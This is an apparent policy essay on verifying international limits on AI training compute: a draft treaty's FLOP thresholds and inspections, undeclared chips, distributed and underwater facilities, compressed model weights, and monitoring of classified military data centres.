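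*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), contains a draft treaty that is the most detailed attempt to turn such access into rules. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds human abilities, which they think could cause human extinction. Military AI is not their main concern, but the treaty's terms would also apply to armies.

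| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
| Register of these chips | Updated at least every 90 days |
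| Moving chips | Needs 14 days' notice and approval |
| Use of the chips | Continuous checks on site, with chips switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use |
| Challenge inspections | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 a year in each country |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so these rules cover clusters far too small for satellites to detect. At high efficiency, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The example targeting model uses 10^20 FLOP, one-hundredth of the lowest threshold, so inspectors would never ask about it.

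The procedure for challenge inspections has a serious flaw. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The chemical weapons ban does not allow this. The two countries with the most advanced AI would thus have the strongest right to keep inspectors out. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by giving both governments all the data that the treaty's technical body collects, and by relying on each country's spies. A veto would also arouse suspicion.

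Thresholds also become less useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that requires 9 × 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^24 in two years. They propose slowing this trend by restricting research on AI methods, and would check compliance by interviewing researchers and monitoring their employment. Those checks are far more intrusive than counting chips. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors cannot block a particular ability forever, and see verification as a way to gain time for defences.

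Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government has the political will for their agreement, and they propose reaching it in stages.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most focus on monitoring known chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits on computing become stricter.

Public evidence about existing chips is incomplete. Epoch AI, a research organisation, located facilities that held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could probably find many more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

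Satellites become unreliable at about 10,000 hidden chips. On the earlier assumptions, that many chips could perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 145 days, and would pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than three days. Satellites alone are therefore nearly good enough to verify a ban on the very largest training runs, but not to verify the limits in the draft.

Tracking new chips from the factory would at least stop the stock of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today, partly because only three firms produce the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles. The United States and China would both have to let inspectors into the supply chain they are competing to control.

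A state might also split its chips between many buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on one model, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. A state could also put its chips under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could build such a site on the necessary scale, and whether others could detect it by its heat, sound or appearance. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build one, so spies and whistleblowers would have a short list of places to start.

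### What chip checks could say about an army

These methods could verify a limit on the largest models, whoever paid for them. If governments agreed to prohibit training models above a certain size without specified tests, inspectors could check training runs at declared sites and look for undeclared sites large enough to break the rule. If an army consented, they might also check its large-scale inference, including whether it was running the model it had declared.

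They could not do the same for the small models on drones. Limits low enough to catch a three-day training run on one chip would require inspectors to monitor ordinary offices and homes, and the training might already have happened.

Even a large model can be copied and run on a machine small enough to go undeclared. Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion weights under full inspection, and a defence ministry obtains a copy. At two bytes per weight, the model needs the memory of 25 H100s, so the ministry would have to declare its machine under the draft agreement. If engineers compressed the weights to one byte each, 13 chips would be enough, and the machine would fall below the limit for declaration. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong security could keep the weights inside a monitored data centre, but this would work only as long as the owner wanted to keep them there.

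The purpose of a computation is even harder to establish. A model that finds lorries in satellite images can help with traffic planning or with an air strike. Recomputing the training run would confirm which images the operator used, but not what anyone intended to do with the model. The requests that users later send to the model would reveal more. Software in a trusted data centre could in theory classify these requests and report only whether any concerned targeting. But governments would first have to agree on a definition of targeting, and an army would have to let the software check its wartime requests.

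None of this would show whether people were making the decisions, as the leaders promised in Shenzhen, because a data centre uses the same chips and power whether an officer studies the AI's proposals for an hour or accepts them at once.

### Classified data centres

Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to monitor. They may hold war plans, intercepted messages and information about weapons' weaknesses, so an inspector could learn much more there than by examining a missile canister. But if an agreement exempted them, they would be an obvious place for any army to carry out a forbidden training run.

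At sensitive sites, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors less physical access than elsewhere, set stricter security rules for their visits, and rely more on automated equipment. This may be the only version that armed forces would consider. They concede that treating sites unequally could make the agreement look unfair and weaken it. Automated equipment is also the least mature part of the plan, and a government would have the most reason and the most skill to defeat it at military sites.

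Another answer is to show that a site is too small to matter. Scher and Thiergart would exclude facilities that cannot support a large training run, and inspectors could partly check this from outside by measuring the electricity supply. A classified site that draws 5 megawatts, for example, can power at most about 5,000 H100s, which would need almost eight years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But they could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 in six days, so this method works only if the limit is high. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden generators, and lower the permitted power whenever more efficient chips appeared.

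Limits on the cables would give more assurance, because they could let an army run models but not train large ones. However, inspectors would have to check the cables inside the building. Managed access, as used at chemical plants, could protect screens and papers, but the host might still fear that an inspector would leave a listening device.

A shared trusted data centre would make most inspection visits unnecessary. The army would bring selected records to it, and the inspectors would receive only a verdict. A leak of a commercial model would at worst give a rival an expensive product, but a leak of a military model might show the rival how to deceive it in battle. An army could reasonably refuse to use the centre until experts from both sides had spent years attacking its equipment without success.

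Staff could report violations that monitoring equipment missed, and the draft agreement provides for their protection and asylum. But in a classified programme, their government would probably call reporting a violation treason. Scher and colleagues admit that rewards for whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to defect.

Baker and colleagues note that even declaring a site is risky, because an enemy could use the list to choose targets. They respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. But those missiles belonged to forces that could retaliate against an attack, unlike Iran's declared enrichment plants.

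The most achievable arrangement is probably to let armies keep small classified sites, have inspectors verify from outside that those sites are small, and require very large training runs to take place at sites inspectors can enter. An army could accept this without showing anyone its war plans. But a site with 5,000 chips would be too small to train a frontier model in any useful time and could still run hundreds of copies of one for commanders in a war.
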